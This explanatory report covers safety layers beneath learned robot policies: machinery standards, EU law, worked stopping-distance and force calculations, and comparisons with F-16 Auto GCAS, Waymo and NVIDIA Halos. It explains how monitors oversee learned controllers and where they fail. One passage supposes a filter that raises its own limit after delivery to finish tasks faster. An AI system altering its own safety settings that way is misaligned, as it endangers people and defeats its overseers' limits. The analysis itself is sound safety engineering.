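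| PL | Matching SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which machinery standards don't use.

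Engineers calculate a stop function's rate of dangerous failure from the known failure rates of its parts and how they are connected, rather than by running it for ten million hours. Suppose a stop has two independent channels, either of which can halt the robot. Each fails dangerously once per 100,000 hours on average, and a daily self-test finds any failure. The chance that both fail on the same day is (24/100,000)², or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if 5% of failures disable both channels at once, as a power surge might, they add 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. These shared failures then account for nearly all the risk, and they raise the stop's failure rate from far below the PL e band into the PL d band.

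The calculation works for relays because they wear out at random and manufacturers have records of how often they fail. A programming error, however, is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. The standards therefore call for written requirements, reviews and tests during software development instead of assigning software a failure rate.

### Mistakes the rating doesn't cover

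The failure bands apply to the safety function, not the policy above it. Suppose a policy drives the arm at somebody once an hour, and a PL d stop catches every one of these movements while it is working. An accident then happens only after the stop has failed, and it fails less than once in a million hours. Showing by testing alone that the policy causes accidents this rarely would take the three million hours calculated earlier.

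The assumption that a working stop catches every dangerous movement can be wrong. If a laser scanner sweeps the floor at ankle height, someone outside the scanned area can lean over the table and put their head in the arm's path. The arm then hits them even though the scanner and the stop work as specified. A neural network that fails to recognise a crouching person poses the same problem. No hardware has broken, so the mistake isn't counted as a dangerous hardware failure.

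### ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot, which it treats as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the surrounding cell. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025, the first major revision since 2011.

The old edition required PL d and category 3 for the safety-related control functions. Category 3 means that no single fault may disable the function, which in practice usually takes two channels. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that this blanket rule has largely gone. An annex to Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application and gives each a default level. These are four of them:

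| Function | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions under the protective device's control cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | A protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Speed stays within a set limit of at most 250 millimetres a second | PL d or SIL 2 |

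The enabling function is the grip switch on a hand-held control, which an operator must hold in position for the robot to move. The emergency stop probably has a lower default because it only backs up the other safeguards and works only if somebody presses it. Designers can depart from a default if they carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment.

KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two product specialists at an automation company, describes the draft standard's alternatives to category 3. One was a SIL 2 function that tolerates a single hardware fault. Another was a SIL 2 function of any structure with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 2.3 million hours. The specialists wondered whether the second option would bring single-channel safety systems into robotics. A single channel would suit a safety filter that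 is hard to duplicate, but it would have to be very reliable.

The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I is for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only PL b. Part 1 includes a test of the maximum force such a robot can exert. Class II contains all other robots, the great majority.

ISO has also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 specification for robots that share a space with people, and has dropped the term "collaborative robot". According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, designers can develop and validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot by itself. For example, the same light, padded arm might be safe next to people when it holds a sponge but dangerous when it holds a knife.

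ISO's definition of a robot application includes the workpieces and the task program, so an assessment starts from known objects and a known task. This is hard to apply to a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), because users can give it a new task in a sentence, and that task may involve a hazardous object such as scissors. The manufacturer has to either restrict what the robot may pick up or assess it with the most hazardous object it could hold.

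The standard covers only workplaces where the public has no access and the people present are working adults. That takes in warehouses and laboratories but leaves out homes, hospitals and shops. (ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance.)

In the European Union, a machine that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts of ISO 10218:2025 this status under the 2006 Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. The directive expires on 20 January 2027, and the decision repeals the whole list of standards that day without carrying it over to the new regulation that replaces the directive. In January 2025, the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies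 for a set of standards to support the new regulation, in its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025).

### Speed and separation monitoring

A robot under speed and separation monitoring has to be able to stop before a person can reach it. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which this is still possible:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

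Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's speed towards them. T_r is the time from detection until the brakes act. T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it travels while stopping. C allows for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot moving at 1 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

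| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot moves before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot brakes | measured | 0.15 |
| Allowances C and Z | assumed | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.09 |

If the gap falls below 1.09 metres, the robot has to slow down or stop. That distance is longer than the reach (about 0.86 metres) of the Franka arm used in many of the experiments described earlier.

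The filters in those experiments worked with clearances of a few centimetres. At the settings in the AEGIS study, a gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second starts to slow only 2 centimetres from the carton. More than half of the 1.09 metres comes from the person's movement, whereas most obstacles in the experiments stood still and some of the others moved at 5 centimetres a second. The rest of the difference comes from reaction time, braking and sensor error, which a simulation can set close to zero.

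Even a slow robot needs a considerable separation distance. At 0.25 metres a second, with the same brakes, the distance is still 0.51 metres. A robot that is barely moving needs 0.36 metres, because the person keeps walking while the system reacts and the allowances don't shrink. ISO/TS 15066 let designers replace the assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres a second with the person's measured speed, which would greatly reduce the distance for someone sitting still. But the measurement then becomes part of the safety function and needs its own rating.

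The mathematics is close to that of a barrier function. If d is the measured gap, h = d − S is the "distance minus stopping distance" barrier from the earlier section, with the person's movement and the allowances added to the stopping distance. A rated monitor differs from a research filter mainly in the numbers that go into S and the evidence behind them.

### Power and force limiting

People who work at the same table as a robot will often be closer to it than any of these distances. The alternative is power and force limiting, which allows contact that is too gentle to injure. IBF Solutions reports that this approach has become much more important in recent years and that robots using it usually work without fences.

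The standard sets separate force and pressure limits for two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot hits a body part that is free to move away, and in quasi-static contact, it clamps the body part against something. For both the hand and the chest, the 2016 specification set the force limit at 140 newtons for quasi-static contact and 280 newtons for transient contact.

Designers can turn a force limit into a speed limit. The specification treats the body part as a spring and estimates the peak force of a free impact as

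F = v√(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

where k is the stiffness of the body part and the two masses are the effective masses that collide. It gives the chest a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and the hand 0.6 kilograms and 75,000 newtons per metre. For a robot with an effective mass of 5 kilograms, the limit of 280 newtons allows about 0.84 metres a second against the chest and 1.4 against the hand. The hand permits a higher speed because it is light, so the robot knocks it aside. If the hand is trapped against the table, this calculation no longer applies, and the motors have to stop pushing before the force reaches 140 newtons.

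The pressure limit matters most for edges. A clamping force of 50 newtons is well within the force limit, but applied over a tenth of a square centimetre it produces a pressure of 500 newtons per square centimetre, more than the specification allowed anywhere on a clamped hand. Gripper fingers and workpieces can therefore fail an assessment that the arm passes.

Rated limits on a robot's speed and joint torques suit a learned policy because they apply whatever the policy commands. The robot can monitor its own speed, and on many designs its joint torques, without detecting people. However, the limits slow the robot all the time, even when the room is empty.

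### When the safety function itself learns

Speed and separation monitoring depends on locating people, and a camera-based neural network can detect an arm reaching over a table that a floor-level scanner misses. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to put machine learning inside the safety function, where its errors directly affect safety.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) addresses the use of AI in and around safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and contains no requirements. It classifies uses of AI by their role. In the role with the most direct effect, a learned component makes decisions inside the safety function, such as a person detector that triggers the stop. In another, the component is outside the safety function but can still affect it, for instance by making the stop act more often. In a third, designers have separated the component from the safety function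 well enough that it has no effect. A VLA above a rated stop belongs in one of the last two roles.

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for Class I but not for Class II, where designers can still identify the properties a component must have and methods that establish them. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A small network that receives positions and speeds might reach Class II. A VLA with billions of weights presumably belongs in Class III, which is a good reason to keep it outside the safety function. One measure the report discusses is a supervision function that keeps an AI system within safe limits, which is very close to the Simplex idea.

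A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the existing guidance into requirements, with further parts for guidance and worked examples. It was still in draft in 2025. Even once published, it will rank below a full international standard because it is a technical specification.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Its definition of a safety component expressly includes software, so a company that sells a filter separately to protect people from other manufacturers' robots would be selling a safety component.

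The regulation has a special procedure for safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The procedure also applies when a manufacturer builds such a system into its own machine, but it covers only the learned safety system, not the whole machine. An independent body has to assess everything in this category, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. A VLA whose rated stop uses no machine learning is not in the category, because the VLA doesn't ensure a safety function. The category could include a camera network that detects people and triggers the stop.

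Whether it does depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define. The obvious reading is a system that keeps learning after delivery, which would exclude most networks on robots because their weights are fixed by then. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy's commentary, argues that any trained model qualifies because it evolved during training. The difference may be small for person detectors, since the regulation puts all protective devices that detect people on a second list. Manufacturers can assess products on that list without an outside body only if they follow harmonised standards that fully cover the product. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) noted that no harmonised standards on AI existed yet under the regulation.

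Some requirements do apply to the policy. If a machine with self-evolving behaviour operates with some autonomy, its control system must not cause it to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". A safety-rated limit on position can enforce the movement space whatever the policy outputs. The defined task is harder to enforce, because geometric limits can't distinguish sorting parcels from opening them. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the machine may not change its own settings if that could create a hazard. A filter that raised its own α after delivery to finish tasks faster could easily break this rule.

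A retrained robot needs a new assessment if the update counts as a substantial modification. The regulation defines this as a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires either new guards with changes to the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. Retraining should rarely meet this definition if the safety layer already covers every output the policy can produce. It is much more likely to do so if the layer was validated only for one policy's typical behaviour.

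The law also exempts machines specially designed for temporary use in research laboratories. This exemption probably covers some of the robots in the experiments described here, whose filters nobody has had to certify.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including AI that serves as a safety component, on matters such as training data and documentation. In July 2026 the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moves these requirements for machines into the Machinery Regulation instead of leaving them as a second set of rules. The Commission must add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation will apply without them for about a year and a half before then, although its general safety requirements cover machines with AI from the start.

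### What a barrier-function filter would need

No machinery standard appears to name control barrier functions. The table of contents of ISO 10218-1 lists speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, and software-based and dynamic limits on motion, but not barrier functions. This doesn't rule them out, because most of the functions in the table above specify a result, and a designer may use any method that achieves it with the required reliability. A manufacturer that chose a CBF-QP would still have to build much of the safety case itself.

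A manufacturer making a safety case for a control barrier function would start by naming the safety function and its result, for example that the robot's speed towards any detected person never exceeds what the separation distance allows, at performance level d (PL d). The proof that the barrier function h stays above zero supports this result, but only for the stated model of the robot. The manufacturer would have to back the model with measurements, and ISO 10218-1 has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance.

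Solver timing is also a problem, because the design of a safety function must account for the longest time the solver can take, and research papers usually report typical times, such as the 0.356 milliseconds per step for AEGIS. If a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres a second and the solver stalls for 100 milliseconds, the gap closes by 26 centimetres. The designer can include the worst case in T_r and set a timer that triggers a protective stop if the answer is late. The program must also stop the robot when no command satisfies every constraint. Agarwal and Raghunathan's program carries out the policy's own command in that case, so it could not serve as a rated function.

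The filter's code needs a development process that satisfies IEC 61508 or ISO 13849, and that process must also cover the solver, compiler and operating system. Parma and colleagues ran their filter through ROS 2 on Ubuntu, so a safety-rated version would require rewriting it for safety hardware. That hardware has to detect its own faults, often by running two channels and comparing their outputs. Two processors can round numbers differently and return slightly different commands, so the designer has to decide how large a difference to allow. KEBA's specialists say that developing and certifying such safety functions often takes several years.

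Sensors are probably the hardest part of meeting these standards. The filters tested beneath VLAs on real robots relied mostly on ordinary cameras and software that wasn't safety-rated, often including neural networks. Safety-rated laser scanners exist, but most scan a single flat plane and would miss a hand above the table.

A manufacturer could reduce the work by rating only a check on the filter's output. Solving a quadratic program takes a varying number of steps, but checking whether a command satisfies the barrier condition takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions. With 168 constraints and seven joints, the check takes about 1,200 multiplications. The solver could then run on an ordinary computer, and a small rated program would stop the robot whenever a command failed the check. The check would still need rated sensors and a verified way of computing h and its gradient.

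An easier arrangement is to leave the filter unrated and put a conventional rated monitor beneath it. The filter steers the robot around people so that the monitor seldom has to stop it, and no one's safety depends on the filter. However, the monitor's distances still apply. With the values in the worked example, the monitor would stop the arm before it came within 5 centimetres of somebody's hand, even if the filter could safely let it pass that close.

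## How do cars and aircraft separate safety from learned control?

F-16 fighters have carried an automatic override since 2014. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles and now have a separate check on their learned driver. Both have a far longer record than any robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA). The comparisons are imperfect because the F-16's system overrides a human pilot rather than a learned policy, and Waymo has published little about how its check works.

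### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is software that takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into terrain account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may have fainted under high g-forces, become disoriented or focused too long on a target.

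The design is a Simplex architecture with a pilot in place of the learned policy. Its backup controller has a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and then pulling up at 5g. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if that manoeuvre began now and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the predicted path touches the buffered terrain, the software takes control. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

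Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres a second (about 390 knots) and needs one second to roll level. It loses 100 metres during the roll and, if its speed stays constant, another 134 metres during the pull-up, so the recovery takes about 235 metres. From a 60-degree dive it would take about 650 metres, and from level flight almost none. A fixed minimum altitude would therefore either be too low for a steep dive or rule out low flying.

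In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn at nearly 9g. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reports that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

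### How late should it act?

An override that acts early leaves more room for error, but it also interrupts pilots who were about to pull up anyway. To find the right moment, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 150 metres in that time, so a recovery that starts between about 385 and 235 metres counts as nuisance-free.

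The requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reports that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, meaning an automatic pull-up with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

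The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* officially credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the head of the company's Israeli branch giving the same figures. The laboratory's page is undated, so its count may be older. To count a save, someone must judge that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious but harder in a case like the first save, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as a recovery from a steep strafing attack, split seconds before impact.

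Neither count comes with a number of false fly-ups, so neither shows how often the system interrupts a pilot needlessly. The U.S. Air Force reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a single failure on 103 test flights, which ended in 2010. If those fly-ups were independent, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But a fly-up can work perfectly even when the pilot didn't need it, so this rate doesn't cover needless interruptions. The Air Force evidently remains satisfied with the system, since its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade it.

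Auto GCAS is also designed to do nothing when its own equipment fails. Separate monitors check the subsystems it depends on and block the recovery if one has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Other rules block the recovery during landing and aerial refuelling.

If Auto GCAS switches itself off, a trained pilot is still flying the aircraft. A robot without its safety layer has only the unverified policy, so it should usually stop. The consequences of errors also differ. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* contrasts the F-16 with a lift, where failing to notice someone between the closing doors is much worse than reopening them for nobody, and a robot arm beside people is more like the lift.

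### A standard for overrides, and learned pilots

ASTM F3269 is the aviation standard for this kind of design. The standards body ASTM International published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. It applies the Simplex arrangement to functions that engineers cannot fully verify, such as neural networks, and requires developers to verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to a level that matches the hazard. Following this practice does not by itself certify an aircraft.

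The best-known flights by agents trained with machine learning took place on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in April 2024 that the agents had flown it 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023. That September, the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

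The X-62A's simulation system, which is older than the learned agents, disengages when the aircraft exceeds preset limits and returns control to a safety pilot. The safety pilots can also disconnect the agent themselves, and DARPA said they never had to do so during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the runtime assurance worked, because automatic limits could have acted before a pilot needed to. The flights are better evidence that this arrangement lets teams change software quickly. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, a pace that would be very hard to sustain if each new version had to be proved safe by itself.

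### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car has to avoid other road users, who move and make their own decisions. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules define safe distances and how a car must respond when a distance becomes unsafe. Because they refer only to positions, speeds and accelerations, engineers can use them to check the output of any planner, learned or not.

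For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst on both sides. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min.

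Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car before it brakes | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 |
| Rear car braking from 21 m/s | 21²/(2 × 4) | 55.13 |
| Front car braking from 20 m/s | 20²/(2 × 8) | −25.00 |
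| Smallest safe gap | | 40.38 |

That is a gap of about two seconds. If the rear car could also guarantee braking at 8 m/s², the required gap would be about 13 metres, so most of the distance comes from the assumption that the car in front may brake twice as hard. If the gap falls below the limit, the rear car must brake at b_min or more after its response time.

The actual gap minus d is another barrier of the form distance minus stopping distance, similar to the one in the standard for industrial robots. The robot standard assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot until it has stopped, whereas RSS assumes that other drivers stay within reasonable limits. A car that allowed for everything other drivers could physically do could hardly drive in traffic.

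A car can therefore obey RSS and still crash. Suppose it is travelling at 20 metres per second when a driver going the same speed cuts in 8 metres ahead and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car brakes equally hard after half a second, but hits the other vehicle about 2.25 seconds after the cut-in, at a relative speed of 4 metres per second. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is responsible. The rules guarantee that no collision happens if everybody follows them, but otherwise they mostly determine who caused it.

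### How Waymo checks its learned driver

Waymo's cars plan with a generative model, a neural network that produces trajectories for the car to follow. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a separate onboard validation layer then verifies these trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physics-based limits and traffic laws. Checking a whole trajectory is closer to black-box Simplex than to a filter that corrects one command at a time.

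A pure end-to-end network turns camera pixels directly into steering commands, so it doesn't provide the information a check like this needs. Waymo's model therefore also outputs a compact description of the scene, including objects and the layout of the road, and Waymo lists safety validation while driving as one use of this description. The whole network is still trained end to end. Designers of VLAs could copy this arrangement, since the filters tested beneath VLAs had to detect obstacles separately.

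The two posts are less clear about how independent the validation layer is. In the 2025 post, the same part of the foundation model generates both the trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". If that part fails to detect a pedestrian, it might plan a path through them and also send the validation layer a signal that the path is clear. Waymo may well have guarded against this, for example by giving the layer its own obstacle detector, but neither post describes such a safeguard.

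In its 2026 post, Waymo calls the layer both "independent" and "AI-based", and mentions reinforcement learning among the layer's techniques. Engineers cannot verify a learned judgement about collision risk the way they can verify a calculation that a car cannot brake harder than its tyres allow. So Waymo has documented a separate check, but not a verified decision module of the kind that Simplex requires. Waymo also doesn't say in its posts what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory, or how often that happens.

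Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. That result reflects the whole system, including its lidar, maps and training, so it doesn't show how many crashes the validation layer prevented. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, claims in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. He could be right, but the posts contain no comparison with the layer switched off. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour its own head start, and Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, presents the first post as an attempt to win trust after deadly incidents involving pets.

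### Two drivers in one car

NVIDIA's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, as the company described it in January 2026, contains two complete stacks. An end-to-end model does most of the driving, while a classical stack of separately engineered modules and explicit rules runs in parallel to provide redundancy and safety guardrails. The human driver has to supervise throughout, so the car has another fallback that a driverless taxi lacks.

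Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, explained the pairing at the CES trade show that month. An evaluator checks whether the end-to-end model can handle the situation confidently, and if not, the classical stack drives. Simplex instead bases the switch on what the backup can still do, not on the main controller's confidence. A confidence test works only if the evaluator detects the model's mistakes, and neural networks are often confidently wrong. The guardrails could catch the mistakes the evaluator misses, but only if they can reject a confident command, and a keynote is weak evidence of whether the production software lets them.

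Tesla and Wayve have gone further towards end-to-end driving. Axios describes both as developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. This design doesn't settle whether anything else can overrule the network. Tesla's owner's manuals list automatic emergency braking as a separate feature and warn drivers not to count on it to prevent a collision, which falls far short of documenting a check on every command the network gives.

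In Wayve's case, the car manufacturer may supply the check. Nissan announced in 2025 that its next driver-assistance system would combine Wayve's driver with Nissan's own lidar-based perception, and promised advanced collision avoidance. The car will therefore have a second source of information about obstacles, but the announcement does not establish that Nissan's software can veto a command from Wayve's. For both companies, the end-to-end driver is well documented but an independent check is not, though one may exist.

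### What carries over to robots

The most useful lesson from Auto GCAS is to keep the override narrow. The system enforces one constraint with one manoeuvre, which pilots already knew from their training, and it needs no model of the mission. A robot arm can have an equally narrow override, such as braking along its present path before it reaches a person. Engineers can then measure the braking distance thousands of times, as the Air Force did with its fly-ups. The 1.5-second criterion is also worth copying. A laboratory could ask people working beside a robot when they would have stopped it, and count any earlier stop as a nuisance.

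Auto GCAS's task is easier than that of a robot's safety layer in two respects. First, it needs only the aircraft's own position and motion and a map of the terrain, so it never has to recognise anything. Second, the terrain doesn't move. The recovery from the 30-degree dive takes about 3.6 seconds, and in that time a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers nearly 6 metres and may change direction.

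The other advantage is that an F-16 nearly always has somewhere safe to go, because the air above it is usually empty and its engine is powerful enough for a steep climb. Not all aircraft have this advantage. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, designs for cargo aircraft and small drones may evaluate three or more escape manoeuvres, and the system that keeps fighters from hitting one another evaluates nine. One popular approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then carry it out.

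A robot in a crowd may have no such manoeuvre. If it stops, someone can still walk into it or trip over it, and if it backs away from one person it may hit another. A car on a motorway can brake, but as the cut-in example shows, braking may come too late even when the car was being driven correctly, and stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end collision.

Designers can make the robot slow down before it needs an emergency stop. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. People may still bump into a slow, light robot that stops in a crowd, but they do so at their own walking speed and are much less likely to be injured. A heavy robot, or one carrying a knife or a pan of hot oil, can cause harm even when stopped, and keeping it out of the crowd may be the only reliable option.

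## Where are robots expected to keep a separate layer?

A company is most likely to keep a separate layer beneath a learned policy where four conditions hold:

1. Contact with the robot could injure somebody.
2. Engineers can write the hazard as a distance, a speed or a force.
3. The robot has a safe fallback, such as stopping.
4. A certifier, regulator or customer demands the layer.

A separate safety layer is useful when the robot could hurt someone, the hazard can be written down for the layer to check, and there is a safe fallback for when a check fails. If people outside the company demand the layer, it stays in place even if the company believes its policy could run alone.

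| Setting | Could contact injure? | Hazard as distance, speed or force? | Safe fallback? | Who demands a layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Yes | Yes | Stop | Certifiers and customers, through ISO 10218 |
| Driverless forklift | Yes | Yes | Brake | Certifiers and customers, through ISO 3691-4 |
| Walking humanoid in a warehouse | Yes, also by falling | Mostly | Only in some states | Customers now, an ISO standard from about 2028 |
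| Wheeled robot in a home | Depends on its weight, speed and load | Partly | Usually stop | Weaker demand, through ISO 13482 |
| Surgical robot | Yes, and contact is its job | Often | Depends on the moment | Medical regulators |

### Factory arms and forklifts

Factory arms meet all four conditions, and manufacturers already sell them with safety-rated functions. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announces what the company calls the first fast industrial arm certified to work without a fence. The arm detects moving objects with built-in range sensors and adjusts its speed to them. Mantis says that the arm has 47 safety functions, compared with 17 on the most common robots, and that all 47 meet performance level d. The Finnish testing company SGS Fimko issued the certificate.

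The arm can reach 90 centimetres and move at up to 10 metres a second. With the 0.1-second reaction time from the earlier example, it would travel a metre at full speed before it began to brake. Presumably it can move that fast only when nobody is near. The announcement gives no stopping distances. The certificate is for ISO 10218-1, which covers only the arm, so whoever adds a gripper still has to assess the finished application.

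Driverless forklifts have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. ISO is drafting another, ISO 26058-1, for other industrial mobile robots. A driverless forklift typically carries a safety-rated laser scanner that stops it when anything enters a zone around it. This works badly inside a lorry trailer, where the forklift has to drive close to the walls and up to pallets already loaded. According to NVIDIA, onboard sensors wrongly detect the walls and cargo as obstacles, and the forklift slows to a crawl or stops.

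### NVIDIA Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026. It combines a computer, an operating system and example applications that manufacturers can use to build safety functions. The computer, IGX Thor, runs neural networks on its main processors. It also has a "functional safety island", a small set of processors with their own memory, power supply and clocks, which NVIDIA keeps as independent as possible from the rest of the chip.

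One of the example applications uses cameras mounted around a warehouse. Four programs process what they record:

- The perception software uses neural networks to track people and vehicles, and reports events such as a person crossing a line on the floor.
- A monitor checks the images for conditions that make the networks unreliable, such as dimmed lights, a blocked lens or a scene unlike the training data.
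- An integrator combines reports from several cameras and discards any that arrive late.
- A decision maker tells the robot to stop, change speed or suspend its own safety system.

The decision maker is a finite state machine, a program with a short list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It can run on the safety island, so a crash in the perception software shouldn't stop it. When the monitor detects an unfamiliar scene, the decision maker falls back to a safe state in which the robot's onboard safety system is active.

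However, isolation is optional. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* also describes running the decision maker on the main processor or on an ordinary Ubuntu computer. NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* leaves the decision maker's logic to the integrator, the company that installs the system, so the integrator is also responsible for verifying it.

Certification was also incomplete at launch. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* reported that TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was still checking whether the computer and operating system were ready to be certified. The camera application is in early access, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* warn against using some of its features in production.

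### Muting a forklift's safety system

Muting a safety function means suspending it temporarily. Factories have long muted light curtains, for example to let a pallet through on a conveyor, using simple sensors to recognise the pallet. In NVIDIA's trailer-loading example, muting relies on AI perception instead.

The decision maker mutes the forklift's onboard safety system when the forklift is in the trailer and nobody is in the trailer or in a restricted zone near the gate. If any of this stops being true, it turns the system back on. Certain faults, such as losing contact with the software that supplies the events, also turn the system on and keep it on until an external controller requests a release.

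The three conditions and the fault hold can each be on or off, so there are 16 combinations. The program mutes the forklift in exactly one of them, and an engineer can check all 16 by hand.

The inputs are much harder to verify. The reference program counts the people in the trailer, adding one when the cameras detect somebody crossing a line into it and subtracting one when somebody leaves. Suppose two workers walk in side by side and the perception software counts them as one. When one of them walks out and clears the restricted zone, the count drops to zero, and the program mutes the safety system with the other worker still inside. The state machine has followed its rules correctly, so running it on an isolated processor wouldn't prevent the error. The monitor probably wouldn't help either, because two people in good light are a familiar scene.

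If somebody walks in once an hour while the safety system is muted, the cameras can miss at most one entry in a million for misses to be as rare as the dangerous failures PL d allows. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing would take about three million entries without a miss. Not every miss would injure someone, but the forklift's own scanner would no longer be a backup.

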